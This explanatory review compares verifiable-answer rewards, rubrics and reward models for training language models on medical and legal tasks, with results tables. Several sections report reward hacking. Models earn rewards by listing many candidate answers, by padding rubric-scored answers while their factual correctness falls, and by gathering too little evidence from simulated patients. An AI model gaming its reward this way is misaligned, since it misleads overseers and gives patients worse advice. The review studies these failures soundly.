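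Shortcuts are more harmful than random guesses. If the model can rule out two of the four options from their wording alone, half of its guesses will be correct, and 43% of its rewards will go to unsound reasoning. The same shortcut works on many questions, so training reinforces it.

### Medical questions without options

One remedy is to remove the answer options from multiple-choice questions. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) did this in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*. They started with 192,000 multiple-choice exam questions, discarded the easy and ambiguous ones, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rest as open questions with a single reference answer. This left 40,000 questions.

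Without multiple-choice options, a program can't grade answers by comparing letters. Diseases and drugs often have several names, and a rule that searched the response for the reference answer graded correctly only 70.5% and 74.5% of the time in two manual checks. GPT-4o, which was also given the reference answer, graded correctly 96.5% and 94.5% of the time, so Chen and colleagues used it as the verifier.

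The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. In the first, GPT-4o attempted each question, and if the verifier rejected its answer, GPT-4o had to backtrack, try a new approach or correct the answer. The successful attempts, including the mistakes made along the way, became about 20,000 worked examples for the Llama model to imitate. In the second stage, the Llama model was trained on other questions by reinforcement learning. It received a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong one and 0 if it skipped the reasoning.

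| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7% | 69.0% | 72.6% |
| MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | 56.0% | 57.9% | 60.4% |
| PubMedQA | 75.2% | 77.7% | 79.2% |
| MMLU-Pro health questions | 52.7% | 53.5% | 58.7% |
| Average of seven tests | 55.4% | 59.8% | 63.9% |

Imitation and reinforcement learning each added about 4 points on average. For a version with 70 billion weights, imitation added 0.7 points and reinforcement learning a further 2.4. Imitating GPT-4o may have helped this version less because it was already strong.

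Reinforcement learning helped more when the model already reasoned at length. It added 1.1 points to a copy that answered directly, 2.6 to one that had learned short explanations and 3.6 to one that had learned long reasoning with corrections. Fine-tuning on the original multiple-choice questions and their answers brought almost no improvement. This suggests the answer key is most useful when the model has several lines of reasoning to choose between.

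### The same extra questions for both methods

The reinforcement-learning stage in that study also used new questions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the method. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the same extra questions for both methods. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. They then selected 7,627 multiple-choice questions that two small models answered correctly no more than half the time and that a classifier rated as needing reasoning more than recall. They trained one copy of the model further on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to these questions, and another on the same questions with GRPO. The table gives the scores on 12,609 questions from 11 benchmarks.

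| Training | Factual questions | Reasoning questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but told to reason step by step | 56.9% | 40.7% | 51.6% |
| Imitation of 23,000 solutions | 60.5% | 47.1% | 56.1% |
| The same, plus imitation on the 7,627 questions | 60.5% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The same 23,000, then reinforcement learning on the 7,627 | 63.6% | 49.0% | 58.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only, on both sets | 59.5% | 43.6% | 54.3% |

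Reinforcement learning and imitation improved reasoning equally, by about 2 points. Only reinforcement learning improved factual recall, by 3.1 points, even though the practice questions emphasized reasoning. When Thapa and colleagues used hard factual questions for practice instead, the overall score was nearly as high, at 58.2%.

They suggest that reinforcement learning teaches a model to drop irrelevant or inaccurate steps. It may also make the model recall facts more reliably. Both copies were trained on the same questions, so the extra gain probably did not come from new facts. This fits the evidence that RLVR mostly makes models more reliable at what they can already do.

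Reinforcement learning did help with reasoning when the researchers tried to mislead the model by beginning its response with a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B, but I am not sure". Accuracy on the reasoning questions fell from 49.1% to 30.0% for the copy trained by extra imitation, and from 49.0% to 37.0% for the copy trained by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on solutions that sometimes opened with a wrong suggestion worked even better and needed no verifier, with overall accuracy falling only from 56.6% to 53.8%.

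### Mathematics and 48 other subjects under the same training

Reinforcement learning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.19 in Chen and colleagues' smaller model and by 1.12 in Thapa and colleagues' model. These gains are small compared with the factor of 4.7 that Huan and colleagues found on MATH-500. But unlike the mathematics model, both medical models had already learned to reason by imitation.

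Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, come closer to a fair comparison. They used school mathematics problems and a Chinese collection of 638,000 university-level exam questions in at least 48 subjects, including medicine and law. They removed the wrong options from the exam questions, leaving each question with only an expert's answer. They also trained a verifier with 7 billion weights to judge whether the last line of a response matched that answer. They trained it on 160,000 judgements by a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

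They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from each collection. The reinforcement-learning rows below use RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares several answers to the same question.

| Training | Mathematics | Exams in 48 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 15.0% |
| Imitation of the reference answers | 45.7% | 23.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with a text-matching rule | 58.5% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with the 7-billion-weight verifier | 63.0% | 28.1% |

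With the model verifier, scores rose by 20 points in mathematics and 13 points on the other exams. Both gains multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. When the verifier gave partial credit according to its confidence, and the training method also changed, the score on the other exams rose to 31.2%. With 100,000 questions and pass-or-fail marks, the score reached 65.0% in mathematics and 35.0% on the other exams, multiplying the odds by 2.4 and 3.1 respectively.

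In the 100,000-question run, scores rose more in the less formal subjects, from 14.9% to 38.5% in the social sciences and from 15.2% to 39.3% in the humanities, compared with 16.3% to 35.1% in science and engineering. These broad groups don't isolate law or medicine, but the results count against the idea that this training works poorly in informal subjects.

The choice of verifier affected scores more than the subject did. With the text-matching rule, the exam score fell from 26.2% with 20,000 training questions to 16.9% with 100,000, possibly because the rule accepted any response containing the reference text, so a model could earn rewards by mentioning many candidate answers. The mathematics score also fell, from a peak of 63.1% to 51.7%. Su and colleagues estimate that a simple rule can check only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the exam questions, because the rest have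 longer answers.

The study's main weakness is that it used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both to train the verifier and to grade the tests. Part of the gain may therefore come from wording that this model is more likely to mark as correct. Its grades closely matched GPT-4o's, but two models can make the same mistakes. Both models also graded against an expert's answer, and a legal memorandum has no such answer.

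### Patients who must be asked

An exam question provides the relevant findings all at once. A doctor has to ask for them and decide when to stop. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, studied this with simulated patients. In their main task, a patient has chest or abdominal pain of unknown severity. The model can ask about 18 findings, one at a time, before choosing one of five actions. Its reward is:

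reward = value of the chosen action − 0.03 × number of questions

An action worth 0.90 earns 0.81 if it is taken after three questions. Murphy and Saenz wrote the simulator, so they could grade every case without error and calculate the best possible policy, which asks 3.9 questions on average.

They trained MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, with GRPO on this reward. Over three runs, the average reward rose from 0.251 to 0.285, but the reward on high-risk cases fell from 0.160 to 0.098. The model also asked fewer questions, 1.8 instead of 2.5. For one patient with an abdominal emergency, the best policy asks about four findings and starts emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.83. The trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient, for a reward of 0.17. Asking so little works well enough on common, milder cases to raise the average.

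Murphy and Saenz then gave extra credit during training for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition:

credit = uncertainty before the answer − uncertainty after it

They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all conditions are equally likely. If there are only two possible conditions and an answer lowers the probability of an emergency from 50% to 10%, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33. In the main task, each unit of reduction earned 0.2, so the question would earn about 0.07, more than the 0.03 deducted for asking it.

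With this credit, the average reward rose to 0.313, while the reward on high-risk cases was 0.157, about the same as before training. The high-risk results are only suggestive, since just two of the 60 test cases were high-risk. The 35 moderate cases provide better evidence. In 67% of them, the model came close to the best possible reward at least once in 12 attempts, compared with 38% when only the outcome counted.

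The extra credit depends on which findings the model asks about and when it stops, but not on the order of the questions, because the total fall in uncertainty is the same whichever answer comes first. Too much credit makes the model ask too many questions. In a task about adjusting blood-thinner doses, doubling the credit from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the number of questions from 2.7 to 4.1 and lowered the average reward.

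These patients are far simpler than real ones, and Murphy and Saenz do not claim that the results show how a model would perform in a clinic. But a program can mark every outcome in the simulation perfectly, so unreliable marking can't explain the problem. Rewarding only the outcome can still teach a model to gather too little evidence.

### Reinforcement learning on legal questions

Developers have also applied RLVR to law, but often together with other rewards. *LegalΔ* (2025) adds a bonus for reasoning that gives the model useful information about the answer. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) uses a general language model to judge whether the reasoning is logical, legally valid and accurate about the provisions it cites. *LegalOne* (2026) trains its model on five kinds of task in turn, moving from knowledge of statutes, which a program can check, to longer work graded with rubrics. These mixtures make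 it hard to tell how much the checkable answers contribute.

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) makes a more useful comparison, between two rewards for training Google's Gemma-3-4B. One copy earned a reward of 10 for correctly predicting a court's final order and 0 otherwise. Another earned rewards for covering the legal issues in a rubric. A language model marked both. The score for reasoning rose from 4.02 to 4.31 with the final-order reward and to 4.77 with the rubric reward, close to the 4.82 of a Gemma model nearly seven times as large.

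The rubric copy had an advantage on this score because it had trained on the same kind of marking. More surprisingly, it also predicted the final order more accurately than the copy trained specifically to predict it. Lucky guesses may be part of the reason. If each case has only a few plausible orders, a model can often predict the right one for bad reasons, as it can on a multiple-choice exam.

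Rewarding a model only for the style of legal reasoning can make it less accurate. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded a model for how legal its answers looked and tested it on 320 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. Properly formatted answers were correct 65.7% of the time after training, compared with 55.6% before, but the later figure is based on only about 35 answers. The questions had an answer key that the reward did not use, so the experiment shows the danger of a poor reward more than any limit of law as a subject.

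### Translating law into a checkable language

Law might also have its own verifier if statutes could be translated into computer programs. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose training a model to translate legal texts into a formal language based on Catala, an existing programming language for statutes. A Catala program sets out a general rule and then its exceptions, as many statutes do. A separate program checks the translation for contradictions, gaps and category errors. It also uses a logic solver to look for any input that would violate a stated condition, such as a requirement that tax owed can't be negative.

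The check supplies the reward for training with GRPO. A well-formed translation earns full marks if it passes a set of tests and partial credit if it fails some conditions. A translation that is not well formed earns nothing. The tests come from legal commentaries and worked examples.

This works best for what Heydari and Leowald call bound determinations, such as deadlines, tax calculations and eligibility rules. For example, a program can check every step in calculating a deadline under German law. If an event on 31 January 2026 triggers a one-month period, the period ends on 28 February because February has no 31st day. That is a Saturday, so the deadline moves to Monday 2 March.

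By contrast, terms such as "reasonable" are what the philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open-textured, meaning that they have clear cases and a margin where people can disagree. Suppose a contract requires notice within a reasonable time. The checker can confirm that an argument considers whether the notice was timely, does so at the right stage and draws a conclusion that follows. But it would accept either "five days was reasonable" or "five days was unreasonable", so the model gets no reward for better judgement on the question the parties dispute.

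Heydari and Leowald reply that precedent makes open terms more definite over time. If a court has held that a moped is a forbidden vehicle in a park because its speed endangers pedestrians, the same reason settles the case of a motor scooter, but not that of an ambulance, which raises a reason the court has not yet weighed. Clients also tend to pay for legal judgement on questions that precedent has not settled, so the checkable share of law could grow without covering much more of that work.

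They have not yet compared their design with other legal AI systems. The nearest evidence they cite is that GPT-4.1 produced valid Catala code for French tax law 88.8% of the time, but valid code can still state the wrong rule. They acknowledge this gap, which weakens their claim that a model can't game the reward. A model could write a program that passes every test but misstates the statute in a situation no test covers. They also propose checking each translation by turning it back into ordinary language, but someone or something would have to judge whether the result means the same as the original.

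### A difficult subject or a shortage of clear questions

On exams, a shortage of clear, checkable questions explains AI's slower progress in some fields better than the subject does. Reinforcement learning improved scores in all three medical exam studies, and Su and colleagues found that the odds of a correct answer rose equally for mathematics and a mixture of other subjects. The evidence is weaker for law because no result here isolates the gain from using an answer key on exam questions.

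More effort can produce more such questions, but only ones with a single best answer. Exam writers prefer these, and Chen and colleagues removed any question that GPT-4o flagged as possibly having more than one. This makes the answer key reliable but leaves out cases in which qualified doctors can defend different treatments.

Narrowing a question has a similar drawback. Ball (2025), in *CAPE*, asked five people to judge 500 model responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.42 when asked whether a response gave good medical advice, and 0.73 when asked whether it recommended only approved drugs and flagged reasons not to use them. The paper promotes Ball's own training method, so the figures need independent confirmation. But even perfect agreement on the narrower question would not show whether the advice was good, because a response can meet both conditions and still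 recommend the wrong treatment.

A right exam answer is therefore good evidence that a model can recall facts and apply them to a case someone else has described, but weaker evidence that it can investigate a case or defend a judgement in writing. For example, GPT-4 ranked far higher on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions than on the essays.

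## Training experiments: replacing the answer check with rubrics and reward models

Essays and consultations have no answer key, but developers can still train a model on them if something else supplies a score, usually a reward model or a rubric. According to the training claim, these substitutes bring smaller gains than RLVR does in checkable fields.

### The same practice with and without an answer key

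Models are usually trained on mathematics with an answer key and on conversation with a reward model, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the subject. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the reward and the subject separately in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion weights, on 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects (mostly scientific), or everyday chat requests. The reward came either from a check against the answer key or from a reward model that wasn't given a reference answer.

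They tested the copies on mathematics and on AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares each copy's answers to 805 everyday instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. The score is the share of comparisons the copy wins, adjusted for answer length.

| Practice prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2026 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 79.8% | 14.3% | 29.9% |
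| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 34.3% |
| Many subjects | Answer key | 77.6% | 12.1% | 35.1% |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 11.4% | 47.8% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 61.2% |

On MATH-500, the copy that practised chat scored within a point of the copy trained by RLVR, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. The two copies also did equally well on short Python functions. After chat practice, the share of MATH-500 problems with a reasoning error fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, so better formatting explains little of the gain.

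This result weakens the claim that training needs an exact check. It is consistent with the theory, which says a model can learn from any verifier that favours right answers over wrong ones. The reward model may well do that, since Yin and colleagues suggest it learned some aspects of correctness from a large collection of human preferences. The result is therefore evidence that training doesn't need an answer key, but not that it can work without any information about which answers are right.

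The answer key kept a lead on AIME, the harder test, and that lead came from the 2025 and 2026 exams, which are less likely than the 2024 exam to be in the pretraining text. Both details favour the answer key, but each exam has only 30 problems. Relying on a Qwen model is also a concern, because random rewards raised an earlier Qwen model's MATH-500 score and Yin and colleagues included no copy trained with random rewards. When they repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the MATH-500 score rose by only 3.2 points with the answer key and 3.6 with chat and the reward model.

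Training with an answer key gave clearly worse results on open-ended conversation. Training on more checkable questions did not help either. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained on 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects, won only 30.3% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. This supports the claim that RLVR improves open-ended answers less than checkable ones.

Part of the rise from 4.3% probably came from learning to finish an answer, since a quarter of the untrained model's answers on a similar test ran into the length limit. The Llama model provides better evidence because it could already follow instructions. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 20.8% to 23.3% after training on mathematics with an answer key, and to 35.1% after training on chat with the reward model instead. Chat training multiplied its odds of success in conversation by 2.1, while RLVR multiplied its odds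 of success on MATH-500 by 1.1. With the same starting model and the same amount of training, the field without answer keys gained more, contrary to the training claim.

However, everyday conversation is not expert work, and none of the tests covers law or clinical advice. The models had at most 8 billion weights, and each run of the main model took about three hours. The judge was also a language model, so it may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the chat copy 21.9% and the mathematics copy 8.9%, so the chat copy still scored higher, but by a smaller margin.

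### How a rubric becomes a reward

A reward model gives one number without saying what earned it. A rubric makes the standard explicit. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the following procedure:

1. A strong language model reads a question and its reference answer, and writes a rubric for that question.
2. The model in training samples 16 responses.
3. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, decides which criteria each response meets.
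4. The training program adds up the weights of those criteria and divides by the total weight.
5. GRPO makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause complications.

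Suppose response A calculates the 780 mEq carefully and recommends all of it. Response B recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger of a larger dose, but shows no calculation. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assigned to each type of criterion, the rewards are:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
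| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the acid measurement | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Does not overlook the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Reward | 5.3 in total | 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

The response with the risky dose scores slightly higher. Each criterion is reasonable, but when the points are added up, correct arithmetic can offset the wrong decision. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall.

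A legal rubric can look much the same. Suppose a client wants to join a competitor of her former employer, but her old contract forbids it. The rubric gives 5 points for identifying the legal test, 4 for applying it to the length and territory of the ban, 4 for answering the former employer's best argument, 3 for citing real legal authorities and 2 for a practical next step. A memo that does everything except answer the employer's argument earns 14 of 18 points, or 78%.

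A memo can earn full marks with either conclusion about whether the ban is enforceable. The rubric's author could add points for the right conclusion, but where lawyers disagree, a model trained with that rubric would learn one lawyer's opinion.

Developers of legal AI often combine rubrics with a known outcome. *LegalEvolver* (2026) trains a model to predict judgments by searching four legal databases. It rewards the correct outcome and the required format, and scores each search against one of 12 rubrics. The rubric depends on the database and on whether the search should help with the sentence, the legal classification of the case or both. *LexReward* (2026) starts from a list of qualities that make legal work good and uses it to write rubrics and train a reward model.

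### Gains over imitation and over an answer key

Gunjal and colleagues measured the benefit of rubrics by training Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 medical conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark graded with rubrics, and testing it on another 1,000.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| The same, but the judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
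| Reinforcement learning, rubrics by physicians | 34.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, rubrics by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by a model did as well as those written by physicians, but only if the model had a reference answer. When it wrote them without one, the score was 32.0%. Expert knowledge was still needed, but as an answer rather than a list of criteria.

The best rubric method multiplied the odds by 2.2 compared with imitation, but only by 1.2 compared with a judge that saw a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini both assigned the rewards and graded the tests, so some of the gain may reflect how that model grades. No copy of the model was trained on exam questions with an answer key, so the experiment can't show whether rubrics work better than plain RLVR in medicine.

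In law, *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* compared a rubric reward with a reward for the correct final order, and the rubric reward did better. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining answer keys for closed problems with rubrics for open questions did better than using either alone. Both results suggest that rubrics can add something an answer key misses, although language models did the marking in the legal study.

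Commercial developers have trained larger medical models this way. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion parameters that practised on simulated patients. Language models proposed criteria, and the company's clinical experts chose which to use and gave each of those a weight from −10 to +10. A second model then learned to write new rubrics during training. Its rubrics agreed with the experts' 92.7% of the time in a test of 100 cases, but the test was lenient because it counted two criteria as consistent if they assessed the same general quality.

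Baichuan-M2 scored above 32% on HealthBench Hard, which only GPT-5 had done before. In the developer's own tests, reported in *Baichuan-M3* (2026), its successor scored 44.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 42.0%. OpenAI had reported 46% for the older GPT-5, so scores from different companies may not be comparable. Baichuan-M2 also went through further medical pretraining and imitation, so its score doesn't isolate the benefit of rubrics. Its rubrics also resemble HealthBench's, including in their range of weights.

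Rubric training does not always beat imitation, which means fine-tuning a model on example responses. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and another on example responses released with the same collection. The imitation copy scored 35.1% on HealthBench and the rubric copy 31.9%, up from 26.1% before training. Imitation also scored higher with a model twice the size. The quality of the examples probably matters, since imitation came last in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment. Rubric training did less damage to performance on other tests. After training on science, the larger model gained 6.9 points on GPQA Diamond with rubrics and lost 12.0 with imitation.

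### How accurately models apply rubrics

A rubric is only as reliable as the model that applies it. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 pairs of a model's output and a single criterion. The outputs were either long research reports or records of a model working on software. People judged whether each output met its criterion, and 18 language models then judged the same pairs.

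The judge was scored on balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of met and unmet criteria that it correctly identifies. Random guessing would score 50% on average.

| Judge | Research reports | Software work |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Human reference | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, an open model | 88.9% | 77.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge of reports, and GPT-5.4 was the best judge of software work. The best models applied these criteria about as well as people did. Scores were lower for software, even though code is checkable, because the criteria covered the whole process, including whether the model had followed project rules. The records of software work were also about seven times as long as the reports.

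Balanced accuracy converts directly into the reward gap that determines how fast a model learns:

reward gap = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

The gap is 0.89 for the best judge of reports and 0.79 for the best judge of software work. If the errors were random, training on a single criterion would need about 1.25 and 1.6 times as many samples, respectively, as with a perfect judge, an increase most developers could manage.

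These figures are probably too optimistic for law and medicine. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that depended on subjective preference or missing information, and they did not test medical or legal work separately. Experts in those fields may also disagree about the remaining criteria.

A model's skill at judging checkable work is also a poor guide to its skill at judging other work. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges. Given a reference answer, the top models judged mathematics correctly 92% to 97% of the time, but managed only 76% to 80% on a test of common sense. The model that best judged whether answers were right or wrong ranked ninth at rating the quality of conversations.

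### Errors that grow during training

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs is a poor guide to what happens once a model starts to optimise for that judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges in medicine and science: GPT-4o-mini, the judge in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies marked the same responses but gave no rewards.

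On medical responses from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the training judge's newly accepted criteria that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine.

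Most mistakes were ordinary grading errors, in which the judge accepted half of a two-part requirement, credited a point the response only implied, or gave credit for the right general topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) found similar errors when training models on medical tasks, and improved results by explicitly checking that the response contained the required information or action.

The weaker judge also led to a worse model. On HealthBench, its score peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger judge reached 31.6% and was still improving when training ended. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends regularly scoring the model's responses with a second, stronger judge to catch this problem, because the training reward can keep rising while the model gets worse.

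### Higher rubric scores and worse advice

Mahmoud and colleagues still found problems in the medical model trained with the stronger judge. They asked the panel to compare it with the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

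Rubrics give far more weight to what a response should contain than to mistakes it should avoid. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to things a response should contain. Nobody can list every way an answer could mislead, though it is easy to list the facts that belong in it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal on HealthBench criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training. These criteria cover, for example, whether an emergency referral is clear. Rubric training raised the overall HealthBench score on one set of cases from 26.6% to 32.1%, but the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1% to 26.0%. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria for the case, one of which required it not to bury the referral in text.

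The paper attributes the loss to adding up separate criteria, as in the bicarbonate example. Before any training, naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Grouping the same criteria, so that a response had to meet every one in a group to earn the group's points, recovered about a third of the loss. Limiting response length recovered almost none of it.

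A more elaborate version of this grouping, with conditions that cancel a group's points, scored 35.0% overall and 36.8% on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model on those criteria. This comparison may undervalue the method, because the untrained model's cautious answers avoid some faults but leave out much of what the full rubrics require. Imitation scored 66.3% on the physicians' criteria, higher than any of the rubric methods.

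These experiments are good evidence that a model can learn to satisfy a rubric without giving better advice, but they did not include independent expert review. Physicians wrote the criteria in the second experiment, but a language model applied them. Neither study had clinicians compare the trained model's advice with the untrained model's. Results can also depend heavily on which model is the judge: in science, one judge chose the untrained model 90.3% of the time and another only 1.2%.

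### Refuted, or restated as a cost

These experiments count against the hypothesis if "checkable" means that a program can compare an answer with a key, run tests or check a proof. Reward models improved conversation more than RLVR did, and rubrics raised scores on open-ended medical advice. The medical evidence is weaker because the scores may have risen without the advice improving.

The results can also fit the hypothesis. Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is a special case of a rubric, with one criterion: whether the answer is correct. On this view, a rubric makes a consultation partly checkable, and fields differ in how much work that takes.

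Grading with rubrics is expensive, whereas a mathematics problem needs only one answer and a program that costs almost nothing. Gunjal and colleagues' medical collection has about 155,000 criteria for 20,000 questions, so grading 16 responses to each question takes about 2.5 million verdicts. At one minute per verdict, a physician would need about 41,000 hours. Developers therefore have to use a model as judge, and the more accurate of the two judges Mahmoud and colleagues used was also substantially more expensive to run.

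The restated hypothesis is harder to test, since its defenders could explain any success by saying that someone had made the field checkable. To be testable, it has to predict that progress depends on the quality of the rubric and the judge, whatever the subject. The results so far fit that prediction fairly well. The stronger judge helped in both medicine and science. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same way of adding up criteria lowered the quality of medical answers by 28.9 points but raised the quality of creative and other writing by 16.0, although writing is at least as hard to check as medicine. The medical rubrics, unlike the writing rubrics, gave credit for merely naming things.

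## Inference experiments: when longer thinking helps in medicine

Answer keys, rubrics and reward models shape a model during training. Test-time compute can improve its answers after training, but if the scaling claim is right, it helps less in judgment-heavy fields than in mathematics.

Medical exams can test that claim fairly only if researchers separate questions that need reasoning from those that need recall, because thinking longer can't supply a missing fact.

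### Sorting recall from reasoning

Thapa and colleagues sorted the questions in 11 medical benchmarks this way. One asks which test on a scraping from the cornea will diagnose rabies, and the model only has to recall the answer. Another describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a tractor. He is pale, sweating and wheezing, and his pupils are small. To choose a treatment, the model has to infer from these signs that he probably has pesticide poisoning, then recall the antidote.

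To sort the questions, they trained a classifier. They started from MedXpertQA, a benchmark in which experts had labelled each question as testing mainly knowledge or mainly reasoning. They fine-tuned PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, on most of these labels and tested it on 100 questions it had not seen. It matched the experts' labels on 81 of them. Across all 11 benchmarks, it rated 32.8% of the questions as reasoning-heavy, but the share varied greatly:

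| Benchmark | Questions | Reasoning-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| MedBullets (exam practice, in two formats) | 616 | 97.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 68.3% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 65.4% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* cases | 603 | 45.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, health and biology | 1,535 | 11.7% |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 8.5% |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 4.2% |

The labels are partly subjective. A second medical expert who sorted the same 100 test questions agreed with the original labels on only 79. A rule based only on word count got 72% right, because reasoning questions tend to open with a long case history.

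Some of the classifier's mistakes fit that pattern. It rated one long case as reasoning-heavy, although the final question was only which test to use to screen for kidney damage in a patient with signs of diabetes. Another question was short and described a boy with bleeding gums and joints whose uncles had the same problem. The classifier rated it as factual, but an expert thought it required reasoning.

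The labels also describe the question, whereas "knowledge-bound" describes why a particular model fails it. The mechanic's case can be reasoning-bound for a model that can name the antidote but misses the small pupils, and knowledge-bound for one that lacks the facts about what pesticides do to the body.

### Do models reason worse than they remember?

All five general models in the study scored lower on reasoning questions than on factual ones. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 64.3% on reasoning and 75.3% on facts. Thapa and colleagues take this as evidence that medical reasoning lags behind medical knowledge.

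However, the two groups of questions come from different mixtures of benchmarks. MedXpertQA is so difficult that DeepSeek-R1 answers only 36% of it correctly, and it supplies 40% of the reasoning questions but only 9% of the factual ones. Recalculating the scores without it gives a different picture:

| Model | Factual, all | Reasoning, all | Factual, without MedXpertQA | Reasoning, without MedXpertQA |
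|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 64% | 79% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, immediate answer | 48% | 36% | 52% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, step by step | 57% | 41% | 61% | 59% |

With one benchmark left out, DeepSeek-R1 does better on reasoning questions than on factual ones, and the gap for the Llama model almost disappears. Within MedXpertQA, DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same on both kinds, 37.5% on facts and 35.9% on reasoning. Omitting a benchmark is a crude correction, but it shows that the overall gap is mostly due to which benchmarks the reasoning questions came from. These scores are therefore weak evidence that models are worse at medical reasoning than at recalling medical facts.

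### Some thinking compared with none

The two Llama rows also show that asking the model to reason step by step before choosing an answer raised its overall factual score by 8.5 points and its reasoning score by 4.7. Without MedXpertQA, on which the model scored poorly either way, the gains were about 9 and 8 points.

On MedQA, thinking raised accuracy on the factual questions from 52.0% to 70.7%, and on the reasoning questions from 52.6% to 60.7%. If thinking only helped to combine facts, the factual questions should have gained much less than the reasoning questions. An immediate answer may use only part of what a model knows, and writing about a disease may bring up a related fact that answers the question. Some of the questions classed as factual may also need a step or two of reasoning.

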